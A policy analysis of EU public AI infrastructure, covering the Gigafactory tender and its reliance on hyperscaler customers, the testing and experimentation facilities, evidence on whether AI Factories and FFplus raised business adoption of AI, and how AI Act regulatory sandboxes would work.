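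The sites may also host defence-related research if the consortium adds stronger security, although they do not have to be able to handle classified information. The 2024 scheme for AI companies ruled out military use.

Anchor customers can be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, and EuroHPC expressly includes hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hyperscaler could rent a block of chips and use it to run services that it sells to its own customers. If a German hospital bought such a service from an American company, the hospital's data would be stored in Europe, but the American company would manage the data and would still have to obey American law. The site's operator would still be responsible for preventing leaks in the underlying infrastructure, and user screening would also cover the rented chips.

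The sovereignty conditions do not limit the share of a site that these customers may take. EuroHPC admits them because a consortium has nearly nine-tenths of its hours to sell and needs large buyers early. Specialised cloud companies can help it open on time and cover its costs.

### Open Future's objection

In a September 2026 opinion piece, Open Future argues that the project is contradictory because the customers big enough to make a Gigafactory viable will probably include the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. Bidders must show that they will have customers, for instance with letters of intent or signed contracts, and customers from outside Europe count. A letter from one hyperscaler may reassure investors more than letters from a hundred start-ups.

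According to the European Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, cited by Open Future, ordinary data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google because these contracts pay back the investment faster. Private investors in a Gigafactory would have the same incentive, so the worry that they would do the same seems realistic.

EuroHPC allows a consortium to start with a few big customers, but the consortium should present a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for bringing in more of Europe's AI companies and industrial users. It must also explain how it would manage the risk of depending on a small group of buyers. The general conditions of the tender do not set a share of the site for European users or a deadline for reaching it, so each bidder can propose its own target. A bidder may lose points for a vague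 plan, and even a precise one could fail after the contract is signed, particularly if a hyperscaler has rented half the site for ten years.

EuroHPC can make the second-phase expansion money conditional on a consortium meeting its contractual obligations. At a large site, that money is up to four times the first-phase sum, so a consortium would have a strong reason to keep its promise to widen its customer base if the contract set dates and percentages for doing so. Without those terms, the exemption could easily become permanent.

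An American hyperscaler could also be a useful tenant for Europe. Its rent would help pay for a site under a European coordinator, and European companies could take over the space when the lease ended. This argument holds only if the site would not otherwise exist. If the hyperscaler would have rented a similar building from a commercial developer anyway, the public guarantee has added little.

Open Future also criticises the size of the sites, arguing that the EU is betting on a kind of AI development that needs very large computing centres, and that building them first pushes European AI in that direction. The two phases limit this risk, because the EU can decline to fund the expansion if European companies turn out to want small specialised models. It would then have committed €1 billion rather than €5 billion. But decision-makers will be under pressure to continue, because seven consortia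 and their host countries will have planned for full-size sites.

### The state of bidding

The deadlines have moved several times. In November, EuroHPC set the deadline for medium sites at 4 February 2027 and kept 3 December for large ones. In the notice on its call page, it also told every consortium with a draft or finished bid in the system to submit it again for technical reasons, so earlier submissions no longer count.

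At the end of November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for the large sites to 30 December, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*, a news-agency story based on reporting in the German newspaper Handelsblatt. The Commission expects to decide the awards in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). That schedule will be difficult to meet for the medium sites, because their bidders have until February to apply.

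Economía Digital reported in October that no bids had arrived, and there appear to have been no public reports of one since, as of early December 2026. Several groups have announced plans, however. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that the telecoms companies Nokia and Telia had teamed up with Nscale, Verda and Skeleton. Their chips would be spread over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). One of the four sites would have to grow to at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, so the project couldn't be split equally into four sites of 25,000.

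Portugal's state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is steering a planned bid for Sines, a port with undersea cables and a good power supply. Portugal would spend up to €200 million on computing time and EuroHPC would match that, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The €200 million is the national share for the first phase of a large site. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said that German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy. They have some reason to worry, because a bidder must describe both phases, although the second has no confirmed funding, and must report foreign financial contributions of €4 million or more per country from the previous three years.

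The German government wants at least one Gigafactory, but the German bids look unsettled. In August, Elektronikpraxis' *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026) listed Deutsche Telekom, the cloud company Ionos and Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of Lidl's parent group) as applicants. Another cloud company, Polarise (2026), announced that it intended to bid in a consortium. Unternehmen-Heute reported on 3 December, citing three unnamed Handelsblatt sources, that Ionos and Vodafone had left a bid they were preparing with the construction group Hochtief. It is unclear whether Hochtief will continue with other partners.

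Deutsche Telekom has not decided whether to invest. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, told reporters in November that the company's investors could not finance a site on the present terms, according to Bernhard's article *Ausverkauft* in the trade magazine Computerworld. Höttges had expected public customers to fill 30% to 35% of a site and now expects 10% to 15% at most. At €2 an hour, €400 million would buy 11%, which is in line with his new estimate. Höttges also complained that operators must keep 60% of their capacity free for the public sector. The tender's provisions on scope and budget contain no such requirement. They do set Layer 2's share of the time that public bodies buy at large sites at 60%, which may be the source of his complaint.

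Telekom has these doubts even though it has found demand for AI computing. Bernhard reports that its AI data centre in Munich, which opened in February 2026, has already sold all its capacity to customers including Siemens and Daimler Truck. Telekom is doubling the number of chips there and raising the power to 20 megawatts, within EuroHPC's range for the first phase of a medium Gigafactory. A private company has found enough customers for a site of roughly that size without the tender's guarantee. A full Gigafactory would need at least six times as much power, and Höttges doubts that the public commitment is large enough to attract investors at that scale.

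## Testing facilities for AI in factories, hospitals, farms and cities

The EU's testing and experimentation facilities are co-funded sites where companies can find faults in their AI products before selling them. Computing time helps a company train a model, but the company also needs to test whether the product works where people will use it. A weeding robot that does well in a laboratory may pull up crops when mud covers its camera, and the X-ray start-up's model may miss fractures on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

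The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes four networks of facilities. AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing, TEF-Health covers healthcare, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, and CitCom.ai covers city services such as energy and transport. Enlit reports that a newer network for the energy sector, EnerTEF, is starting in phases. The original four take products at levels 6 to 8 of the nine-level technology readiness scale. A weeding robot, for example, reaches level 6 when it has worked in a demonstration under realistic conditions, and level 8 when it is complete and qualified for use.

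### Budgets, sites and end dates

The Commission, the Member States and 128 partner organisations launched the four networks in June 2023 with €220 million. Half is EU money spread over five years, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry*. The Commission had planned to give €30 million each to manufacturing, health and farming and €20 million to cities, according to a 2022 Commission FAQ that TEF-Health reproduces in *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. National governments, regions or the partners match the EU's share, which brings the budgets to about €60 million for each of the first three networks and €40 million for CitCom.ai, the cities network. The four networks together cost less than a tenth of what the AI Factories and Antennas have mobilised.

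The money goes to existing hospitals, laboratories and experimental farms, which can use it for equipment and staff but not for buildings. The networks have locations in 16 Member States, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. Each network has large sites called nodes, and some also have smaller satellites, such as test farms. agrifoodTEF, for example, has nodes in Italy, Germany and France and satellites in Poland, Belgium, Sweden and Austria, according to Politecnico di Milano.

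TEF-Health's funding ends on 31 December 2027, according to EBRAINS's *TEF-Health*. AgrifoodTEF's funding ends a month later, according to Fondazione Edmund Mach's *AgriFoodTEF Test and Experimentation Facilities for the Agri Food Domain*. AI-MATTERS runs until 2027. The Commission allows free services only while the funding lasts, and it required every network to plan how to keep operating afterwards.

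### One company's product, from request to report

TEF-Health's first customer was Median Technologies, a French company with about 230 employees that makes eyonis, software for finding cancer in medical images. TEF-Health's *Success story* describes the testing by LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory.

Median and LNE had been in contact before the project and discussed which of LNE's services would suit the company. A company without such a contact searches TEF-Health's online catalogue and fills in a short application. According to EBRAINS's *Service Provider's Pitches #1*, TEF-Health's evaluators check and score the application, then put the company in touch with a testing organisation. The two sides agree on the scope and price before signing a contract.

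LNE first read Median's design documents, risk analysis and plan for evaluating the software, noted missing information and prepared questions. It then met the developers in sessions that resembled a certification audit, using criteria for AI development that it had published in 2021 and adapted for Median. Afterwards, it wrote a report on the strengths and weaknesses of the company's process.

That first service examined how Median builds and checks its eyonis software. LNE measured the software's performance separately, in a second service, by running it on validated datasets. Such a test typically compares the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses and counts the missed cancers and false alarms. Neither published account gives Median's results. The Karolinska Institute in Sweden offers a similar evaluation of imaging models, which typically takes four to six weeks, according to TEF-Health.

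The catalogue lists what appears to be LNE's first service, TEF-Health's *Consulting the Conception, Development and Evaluation Process of AI Systems*, at a full price of €5,000 to €10,000 and a reduced price of €1,500 to €3,500. These prices are tentative, and the amount Median paid is not public. At the catalogue rates, a small company would save about two-thirds. The discount counts as state aid even though the company receives no cash, and a company that has already had more than €300,000 of such aid in three years cannot get the reduced price.

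Discounts vary widely. The Belgian research centre CETIC charges small firms €858 a day instead of €1,144, a quarter less (TEF-Health, *Unlocking Health*, 2026). AI-MATTERS offers small firms free testing (Barbieri, *TEF*, 2025). The French Health Data Hub, which helps researchers and companies use health data, also waived its fee for a call that ran from January to April 2026. Larger companies pay the full price.

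Applicants competed for the free French offer, and a jury scored them on 13 criteria, including medical need, the team's experience and compliance with the AI Act or medical device rules. According to Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026), applicants could not have any shareholders outside the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Read literally, this rule excludes a start-up with a single American investor, whereas EuroHPC's published access rules depend only on where a company is located.

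Tests on farms produce more tangible measurements. To test a weeding robot, two Austrian institutes record the soil and weather on a test field and assess the crops and weeds before and after the robot works. The company gets a report on how many crop plants and weeds there were each time and how much ground they covered, according to agrifoodTEF's *Testing of weeding performance*. The crop count matters because a robot could remove every weed and still ruin the harvest. The company can choose the crop, the location and the number of repetitions, but the season normally lasts only from April to June, so a robot that fails in June may have to wait until the next spring to be tested again.

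### What a test report proves

A report of this kind is good evidence of how one version of a product performed under test conditions, but weaker evidence about other places and later versions. A robot that weeds well in dry Austrian soil may work poorly in wet clay, and a software update can change an imaging model's output on the same scans.

Published results can also leave out details that a buyer would need. CASP, a software company, used AI-MATTERS to test a program that plans the movements of several robots. Futurium's *From Testing to Deployment*, an article on a Commission-hosted platform, reports that the robots avoided every collision and that minor reconfigurations took 5.5 hours instead of one or two months. The article doesn't give the number of runs. Robots that collide in one run out of 20 on average would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing 30 runs without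 a collision, but almost no chance of completing 300.

A testing facility's report doesn't certify that a product complies with the AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale. Depending on the product, the company either does the assessment itself or needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Before the Act became law, the Commission wrote in its FAQ that the facilities should not be seen as replacing certification bodies.

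Median could still include the performance results in the technical documentation for eyonis, and a notified body would decide how much weight to give them. The report on Median's development process would be more useful for finding gaps early. LNE presents its services as preparation for the AI Act that can lead to the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU rules. But LNE based its questions to Median on its own 2021 criteria, and the technical standards for the Act are late, so a company could satisfy LNE and still need to do more to comply with the Act.

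TEF-Health's funding, which subsidises testing, runs out seven months before the Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start to apply on 2 August 2028. Companies that put off testing until close to that deadline may have to pay the full price.

### How many companies use the facilities, and for what kind of AI

According to TEF-Health's *Impact*, the network had contracted 158 services for 100 organisations by August 2026. Of the 98 organisations whose size it had recorded, 95% were small or medium-sized, so the network is reaching the firms it was meant for. Only 23 of the services, about one in seven, crossed a national border, which is a low share for a network that the Commission designed partly to encourage cross-border work. Comparable totals for the other three networks do not appear to be public.

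TEF-Health has contracted few services for its budget. At an even rate over five years, it would have spent about €44 million of its €60 million by the end of August 2026, or nearly €280,000 for each contracted service. That overstates the cost of a test, because the budget also paid for equipment, datasets and setting up the network, and some services are much larger than LNE's review. But TEF-Health would need many more customers in its last year to bring the average anywhere near its catalogue prices.

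TEF-Health also reports that products moved an average of 0.9 readiness levels closer to the market per service. There is no comparison group, and some companies would have advanced without help. In the French call, applicants declared their own starting level. The jury gave points to products it expected to move up, and this selection partly explains the high average.

Most of the AI in these facilities is narrow, meaning it does one task. TEF-Health's listed cases include analysing heart traces, an arm exoskeleton, measuring breathing and predicting urinary infections. FBK's *AI for manufacturing* (2026) mentions cameras that check product quality, software that predicts when a machine will break down, and digital twins, which are computer models of a factory used to try out changes. The Commission set this direction in its first funding programme by choosing edge AI, which runs on or near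 the device that collects the data.

Generative AI is a minor part of the networks' services. TEF-Health's Slovak partners offer chatbot development, and agrifoodTEF uses supercomputers to create synthetic farm data. A hospital that wanted to test an assistant for writing discharge letters could probably find expertise in TEF-Health, since its partners know hospital data and software. Testing whether a general-purpose model can help with cyberattacks requires different skills, which the networks' published services do not cover.

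### When a test is also an advertisement

The people who run a public test site have reasons to want the products tested there to succeed. In *Testing future societies?* (2019), Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer studied this problem in two German energy projects. One was EUREF, a gated campus in Berlin where companies try out electric vehicles and local power grids. The other was a renewable energy network in the rural region of Anhalt. The study drew on three dozen interviews and several periods of fieldwork over five years.

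Both projects were supposed to find out what worked, but they also had to show that Germany's energy transition was succeeding. Politicians took visiting delegations to EUREF, and engineers there felt pressure to display technology they considered immature. In Anhalt, one participant argued that if the project made no significant progress, the national transition would fail too. Few people therefore had an interest in a negative result, and neither project had an agreed definition of failure. Engels and colleagues conclude that test beds help to establish the technologies they are supposed to test.

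EUREF and Anhalt tried out whole ways of organising energy, while an EU facility usually tests one product for one customer. Measurements such as weed counts leave less room for interpretation than a judgement on a region's future. The finding therefore applies less to the measurements than to who chooses the test, who sees the result and how the facility describes it afterwards.

The facilities have incentives to promote the products they test. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of Automatic Machines and Agricultural Robots* describes a robot evaluation in which the testers agree the protocol with the customer and adjust the spacing between crop rows to suit the robot. This is sensible when a company wants to improve a prototype, but a farmer whose rows are closer together learns little from the result. TEF-Health recommends the Karolinska report as a way to build trust and "showcase the model’s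 capabilities". The French call included communication events among its free services.

Some of the publicity reads like advertising. agrifoodTEF's *FarmingGT*, a success story about a weeding robot, praises the robot's "unmatched precision" and suggests that farmers in Spain and Portugal could use it. It links to the Austrian weeding test but gives no measured result from it. The wider programme has similar aims, and Adra's *CoordinaTEF* lists rolling out European technology and building public trust among the four networks' common goals. CoordinaTEF, the project that coordinates the networks, collects their performance indicators and also runs publicity for them, according to Trust-IT, one of its partners.

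Testers sometimes also help develop the product. The Belgian institute ILVO both tested a spraying robot and provided engineering support for it, according to agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries*. In RISE's *Ekobots unique robot contributes to sustainable agriculture*, the Swedish robot maker Ekobot calls its tester, the research institute RISE, "an independent and involved party" in its product development. Engineers who helped build a machine know where to look for faults, but they are also judging their own work.

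The facilities have some safeguards. ILVO tested the sprayer in an accredited laboratory, meaning one whose competence an outside body has checked. LNE used validated datasets, so Median could not supply its own easiest images. But the Commission said in its FAQ that it welcomed expertise in the international standard for testing laboratories, and did not require accreditation.

Engels and colleagues recommend peer review, planning for failure and checkpoints at which a project can be stopped. TEF-Health's published procedure contains little of this for individual tests. When a service ends, the tester and the customer each fill in an evaluation form, and TEF-Health sends periodic summaries to the Commission and the national funders. The procedure doesn't include an outside expert's review of the test.

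FIWARE, a foundation for open-source software, compares the facilities to Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars. But Euro NCAP publishes poor ratings as well as good ones, while a facility gives its report to the customer, who can show a good one to investors and withhold a bad one. Publishing every report would drive away small companies, which come to find faults while they can still fix them. Each facility could instead record the pass mark before a test and publish how many products missed it, without naming them. This would show buyers how often products fail, and it would add little work because TEF-Health already publishes anonymous totals.

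## Whether public facilities have spread AI into industry

The share of European businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, but there is little evidence that public facilities caused much of the increase. The figures come from a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) summarises Eurostat's latest report.

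### Who has adopted AI, and for what

In 2024, 41% of large EU businesses used AI, compared with 21% of medium-sized and 11% of small ones, according to Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), which cites Eurostat. Adoption has risen, but Gruppo TIM reports that it remains limited among smaller firms, which the free computing time is mainly meant to help.

The most common use of AI in 2025 was analysing written language, which 11.8% of businesses did, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Another 9.5%u​sed it to create images, video or audio, and 8.8% to generate text or speech. Manufacturers that use AI do so mostly for marketing, sales and administration, Inzonex reports. A company can do all of this with a commercial subscription. The machine-tool maker would count as an AI user once its sales staff began writing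 brochures with a chatbot, even if it had no contact with an AI Factory.

Much of the growth also happened before the Factories could have caused it, since adoption had already reached 13.5% in 2024, the year before the first ones opened.

Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Denmark has the highest adoption rate in the EU, 42%, and had the fastest growth in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). It doesn't host an AI Factory. Romania, Poland and Bulgaria, which all do, have the lowest rates, all under 9%. This doesn't show that Factories hold adoption back, because most of the new machines had not been installed when Eurostat did its survey, and Denmark may already have had more firms ready to use AI.

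### How many projects the supercomputers have served

EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours of computing time to 2,334 projects since December 2021, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), a presentation from January. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. The total can't be converted into GPU-hours because about two-thirds of EuroHPC's nodes have no GPUs (AI chips), while the rest have about four each on average. It also covers every kind of research, including simulations unrelated to AI.

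The figures date from October 2025 or earlier, since EuroHPC JU's *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2025) gave the same ones that month. Neither presentation shows how much of the computing time went to companies. In its draft *Industrial HPC Usage in Europe*, ETP4HPC, an association for the supercomputing industry, expected scientists to remain the main users and warned that putting industrial users on the same machines would cause unforeseen difficulties.

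Even without a breakdown, it is clear that the supercomputers have supported too few projects to account directly for much of the rise in business use of AI. The EU has more than a million businesses with at least ten employees, so the 6.5-point rise in 2025 means at least 65,000 more businesses using AI in one year. Even if every project since 2021 had brought AI to a different company, the total would be less than 4% of that one-year increase.

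The indirect effect could be larger, because one supplier can provide AI to many customers. UBITECH, a Greek company that used the Leonardo supercomputer to train language models for the energy sector, already handles over 580,000 chatbot conversations a month in 15 countries. If its new models improve that service, many energy companies and households will benefit without applying to EuroHPC, and a count of supercomputer users would not include them.

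### What Interface found in thirteen Factories

The most detailed outside assessment of the network is *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), by the think tank Interface. It compares the computers, partner organisations and surrounding regions of the thirteen Factories that EuroHPC had selected before October 2025, and uses an EU scoreboard to judge how innovative each region was. Interface had no data on who used the machines, so the study is better evidence of what the Factories are equipped to do than of what they have achieved.

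Research bodies dominate the consortia that run the Factories. Ten of the thirteen Factories have at least one university or research institute as a partner, two (in Spain and Finland) have none, and one is unaccounted for. Research institutions alone lead the Swedish and Greek Factories and one in Poland. Slightly more than half include a private partner or an organisation that supports companies. Only three help users find investors or grants, and one pays for proofs of concept.

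Interface worries that researchers, who tend to work on long-term and open questions, will not understand the short-term needs of small companies. This is plausible, but a list of partners is indirect evidence of how well a Factory will serve firms. A university with a good industry office may serve them better than a trade association that joined the consortium and then did little. Interface has similar doubts about the Spanish and Finnish Factories, which government organisations lead, so it is concerned more about the lack of companies than about the involvement of academics.

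Nine of the thirteen Factories cover at least five sectors. Only HammerHAI in Stuttgart concentrates on engineering and manufacturing, the region's main strengths. A few others partly match local industry, such as the Italian Factory in farming and food and the Swedish one in computer games. Interface concludes that most Factories are general-purpose facilities, despite the specialisms they advertise.

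A Factory that covers several sectors can use the same processors to train models on crops and on cars. It may need different advisers, though, because one who knows how to prepare hospital scans may know nothing about vibration data from a lathe. The EU gives each Factory at most about €5 million a year for staff and services, so one that covers five sectors has, on average, at most about €1 million for each.

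Five of the thirteen Factories are in regions that the EU scoreboard classes as leading innovators, four are in strong regions, and four are in moderate or emerging ones. Only two are in or near major centres of AI talent. Interface fears that machines in weaker regions will stand partly idle because there are too few experts nearby to use them. But if the aim is to spread AI to firms that would not otherwise adopt it, some Factories should be in those regions. Companies elsewhere can use the spare computing time remotely, while local companies can meet advisers in person.

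Interface's main conclusion is that the Factories suit research and medium-sized models better than commercial use at scale. It expects companies to use them to try out ideas and fine-tune existing models. But if hospitals began to use the X-ray start-up's model every day, the start-up would need computing power for every scan, for as long as it had customers, and an allocation from EuroHPC ends after a year at most. A cloud company can add chips within minutes for any paying customer, so Interface recommends that the Factories help successful users move to commercial providers.

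It also describes a gap between the Factories, where companies experiment, and the Gigafactories, which it predicted would serve a small group of firms training very large models. The tender published in July 2026 partly addresses this criticism by reserving a large share of the publicly bought computing time for ready-made AI services. This can close the gap only if consortia bid for the sites and build them.

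### Models trained on public machines

Developers can train useful language models on public supercomputers. The language-technology company Tilde trained TildeOpen, which has more than 30 billion parameters, on LUMI and JUPITER. Outside the AI Factory network, researchers in Switzerland trained an open model with 70 billion parameters on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia chips.

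A rough calculation shows why Interface calls such models medium-sized. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose the text has 10 trillion tokens and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs about 1.25 million GPU-hours, one with 70 billion about 2.9 million, and one with 400 billion about 16.7 million.

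At MareNostrum 5's limit of 339,000 GPU-hours a month, the smallest of these models would take under four months, the middle one about nine months and the largest about four years. Only the two smaller models would fit into a 12-month allocation. EuroHPC's total capacity is also limited. In January 2026, all its working supercomputers together had 30,324 AI chips, with another 27,104 due soon. The American company xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis had 200,000 by itself when Interface wrote its study.

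TildeOpen is better evidence of technical ability than of adoption. It would count as a success for industrial policy if businesses used it to translate documents or answer customers in languages that other models handle badly, but Interface gives no figures for such use. Tilde has since moved closer to ordinary business use with an EU-funded project to build a search and question-answering system that companies can run on their own computers.

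### What small firms did with public help

That project belongs to FFplus, a programme that EuroHPC funds to help small firms use supercomputers. FFplus runs until 2029 and has €24.5 million for six calls, according to EuroCC Greece's *FFplus first tranche of business experiments and innovation studies get underway*. It supports business experiments for firms with little or no experience of supercomputing, and innovation studies for firms that already work with generative AI. In the first round, it funded 19 business experiments and 18 innovation studies, with about €4 million for each group, or a little over €200,000 per project.

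FFplus tells the companies' stories in two booklets, *Fortissimo Plus Success Stories Innovation Studies* (2026) and *Fortissimo Plus Success Stories Business Experiments* (2026). Some of the benefits described in them have already appeared, and others are forecasts.

| Company | Project | Reported result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodeticca Vision, Slovakia | Mapping from satellite and aerial images | Typical project cost cut from €170,000 to €25,500 | Growth in new European markets |
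| BIOEMTECH, Greece | Estimating radiation doses during preclinical imaging | Under 20 seconds instead of several hours | €0.8–1.0 million in additional revenue |
| BRM AERO, Czechia | Designing aircraft wings and flaps | Design 13.7 kg lighter, with 6.4% lower specific fuel consumption | €14 million profit over five years |
| PerPlant, Denmark | Detecting weeds from a moving tractor | AI training time halved, 50 paying customers | 700 units sold over five years |

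The technical results are impressive if they hold up, but FFplus edited and published the booklets itself and doesn't fully explain some of the numbers. Puxano, a Belgian company that works out the structure of proteins, reportedly made the training of its model about 100 times faster. The same account reports that each step became 20 times faster, from 30 seconds to 1.5, but doesn't explain the rest of the gain.

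FFplus also presents all 18 innovation studies and 18 of the 19 business experiments as success stories. A programme that supports risky projects should expect some to fail, so FFplus probably has a generous definition of success.

Not all of these projects involve AI. The Italian company RF Microtech, for example, used Leonardo to simulate satellite parts. Few of the projects had reached the market. In its second call for innovation studies, FFplus (2026) put deployment and commercial exploitation "explicitly out of scope", so the funding covers developing and evaluating a model but not putting it into customers' hands. The German company SSC built a model that reads technical drawings but had not yet integrated it into its product at the time of the booklet. PerPlant's 50 paying customers are the clearest sign of adoption, although the booklet doesn't say how many of them joined because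 of the improvements.

The second FFplus call for innovation studies reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre that helps run the programme. Demand for the programme is strong, but it may not reflect demand for supercomputers. FFplus also offers grants, and many companies would apply quickly for €200,000 even without access to a supercomputer.

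### How to tell whether the facilities made the difference

A company that succeeds after receiving help might have succeeded anyway. SSC's project needed about 6,500 GPU node-hours. With four chips per node, that is 26,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about €52,000 to rent at €2 an hour. An established software company could probably afford this. Puxano used 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost €400,000 at the same price, and a small firm would struggle much more to pay that. The public machine therefore probably mattered more to Puxano than to SSC, although each counts as one success story.

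Comparing the funded firms with average firms of the same size would exaggerate the effect. Companies that apply for supercomputing time tend to be more ambitious and technically skilled than those that don't, and reviewers then pick the most promising applicants.

A fairer comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, uses the companies just above and just below the cut-off for funding. FFplus received 126 proposals for its first business experiments, and external experts helped to choose the 19 winners. If reviewers rank the proposals, the one in 19th place is unlikely to be much better than the one in 20th. After two or three years, researchers could ask companies on both sides of the cut-off whether they had put an AI product into use. If clearly more of the funded companies had done so, the support would be the most likely reason.

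The main problem is that the sample is too small. Suppose that half of the rejected firms would have a working product after two years, and that support raises this to 70%. Researchers would need about 90 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. FFplus funded 19 business experiments in its first call, and only a few of those can have been near the cut-off. Combining all six calls would help, but probably only enough to detect a very large effect.

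FFplus could learn more from the same applications if it funded the best proposals, rejected the weak ones, and chose at random among those in the middle. With 250 proposals in a call, that middle group could be large. Applicants might dislike having luck decide, but luck already plays a part when experts must rank dozens of similar proposals.

EuroHPC's ordinary access modes are harder to study this way. Playground and Fast Lane do not rank applicants competitively, so no companies are narrowly rejected. The older 2024 scheme had a pass mark, and EuroHPC could still contact applicants who scored just above or below it.

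Such a comparison would measure the effect of the whole package, including the grant, the chips and expert help. To find out what the public supercomputer adds, FFplus would have to give some winners a voucher for a commercial cloud instead. If those winners did as well as the others, the EU could support small firms without buying so many machines.

In May 2024, before the AI Factories existed, the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission for failing to check AI projects after they ended and for lacking an accurate overview of EU-funded projects, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The auditors also found "little success in developing Europe's AI ecosystem", as Research Professional News' *Audit finds EU has not kept up with other global powers* reported.

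Nearly two years later, the Commission was still describing progress mainly by what it had set up. Its report on the first year of the AI Continent Action Plan, as summarised by The Brussels Times, counted Factories, Antennas, expressions of interest in Gigafactories and funding calls worth up to €1 billion. These figures measure the EU's activity but don't show whether companies are any closer to using AI.

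### The network is young, and it offers more than chips

Supporters can reasonably answer that it is too early to judge the Factories. In January 2026, 12 of the 19 were still waiting for their first machine, and another six were giving users access to older machines until new ones or upgrades arrived. Only the German Factory built around JUPITER had its intended computer in place. In March, EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) said the Factories and Antennas would gradually become operational during the year. A separate supercomputer designed for industrial users has progressed even more slowly. In November, EuroHPC JU published decisions to cancel the tender for it and start a new one. A company that fine-tunes a model on a Factory's computer in late 2026 may not have a product to sell until 2028.

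This defence is weaker for the older programmes. Companies have been able to use EuroHPC's machines since December 2021. FFplus continues a series of projects that began in 2013 and produced 120 success stories from more than 130 experiments before FFplus started. The earliest participants have had about ten years to turn their results into products, so someone could ask them whether they still use what they built.

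Supporters also argue that the Factories' advice and training matter as much as their chips. In Luxinnovation's *Luxembourg AI Factory*, Luxembourg's economy minister, Lex Delles, describes the Factory as "a genuine one-stop shop" that helps companies of every size from the first idea to implementation. The FFplus projects give this view some support. Slovakia's national supercomputing centre contributed expertise in large-scale data processing and model training to Geodeticca Vision's project. SSC reports that three or four of its employees gained advanced skills in AI and supercomputing. They can use these skills on any computer.

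If small firms lag behind mainly because they lack skilled staff, advice could increase adoption more than free GPU-hours, and it costs much less. An adviser might tell the machine-tool maker to buy an existing assistant for its repair manuals instead of training one. That would be good advice and would add one company to Eurostat's count of AI users, but the Factory would have no computing time to record. A Factory judged on the GPU-hours it hands out would therefore have a reason not to give such advice.

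## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time while a regulator supervises and advises. Sandboxes are meant to help companies learn early what the AI Act requires before they can sell a product. A company may not know this even after training a model on a public supercomputer and testing it in a public facility. A sandbox can be physical, digital or a mixture of the two, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

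Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea of sandboxes to British rules for financial technology in 2016. It cites studies suggesting that such schemes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act adapt the idea to AI, but leave many details to an implementing regulation that the Commission must adopt. The European Commission's draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), is not in force, but it gives the fullest account of how a sandbox would work.

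### From application to exit report

The X-ray start-up is unsure what evidence it needs to show that its model works on patients of all ages. Any provider or prospective provider that meets the criteria may apply to a sandbox, alone or with a customer such as a hospital, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. Under the Commission's draft, the product must not be on the market yet, unless the company is about to modify it substantially.

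The authority then considers whether the company has a specific regulatory or practical problem that calls for a sandbox, and how much other companies could learn from the case. It also looks at the public benefit, the novelty of the system, and the project's maturity and economic viability. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the economic viability test because the AI Act contains no such criterion and authorities may find it impossible to apply. The objection seems right, since officials who enforce product rules have no special skill in judging business plans.

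The start-up gets an answer within three months and can appeal against a refusal. By comparison, EuroHPC promises to approve up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days. Small and medium-sized companies take part for free, apart from exceptional costs, while larger ones may have to pay. Under the draft, a company with no office or branch in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative who can be held liable.

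Next, the two sides agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the aims, the timetable with an end date, the legal requirements they will examine, and whether the project uses personal data. If the risks require it, the plan also includes safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The start-up's plan might cover how it chose its training images and how a radiologist can overrule the software. Both sides must agree to any later changes.

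The start-up can then develop, train and test its system under supervision. The authority keeps records and can ask for more information. If the plan includes a hospital trial, the authority and the start-up must agree on specific safeguards for patients' health, safety and rights. For example, radiologists could read every image themselves before seeing the software's answer.

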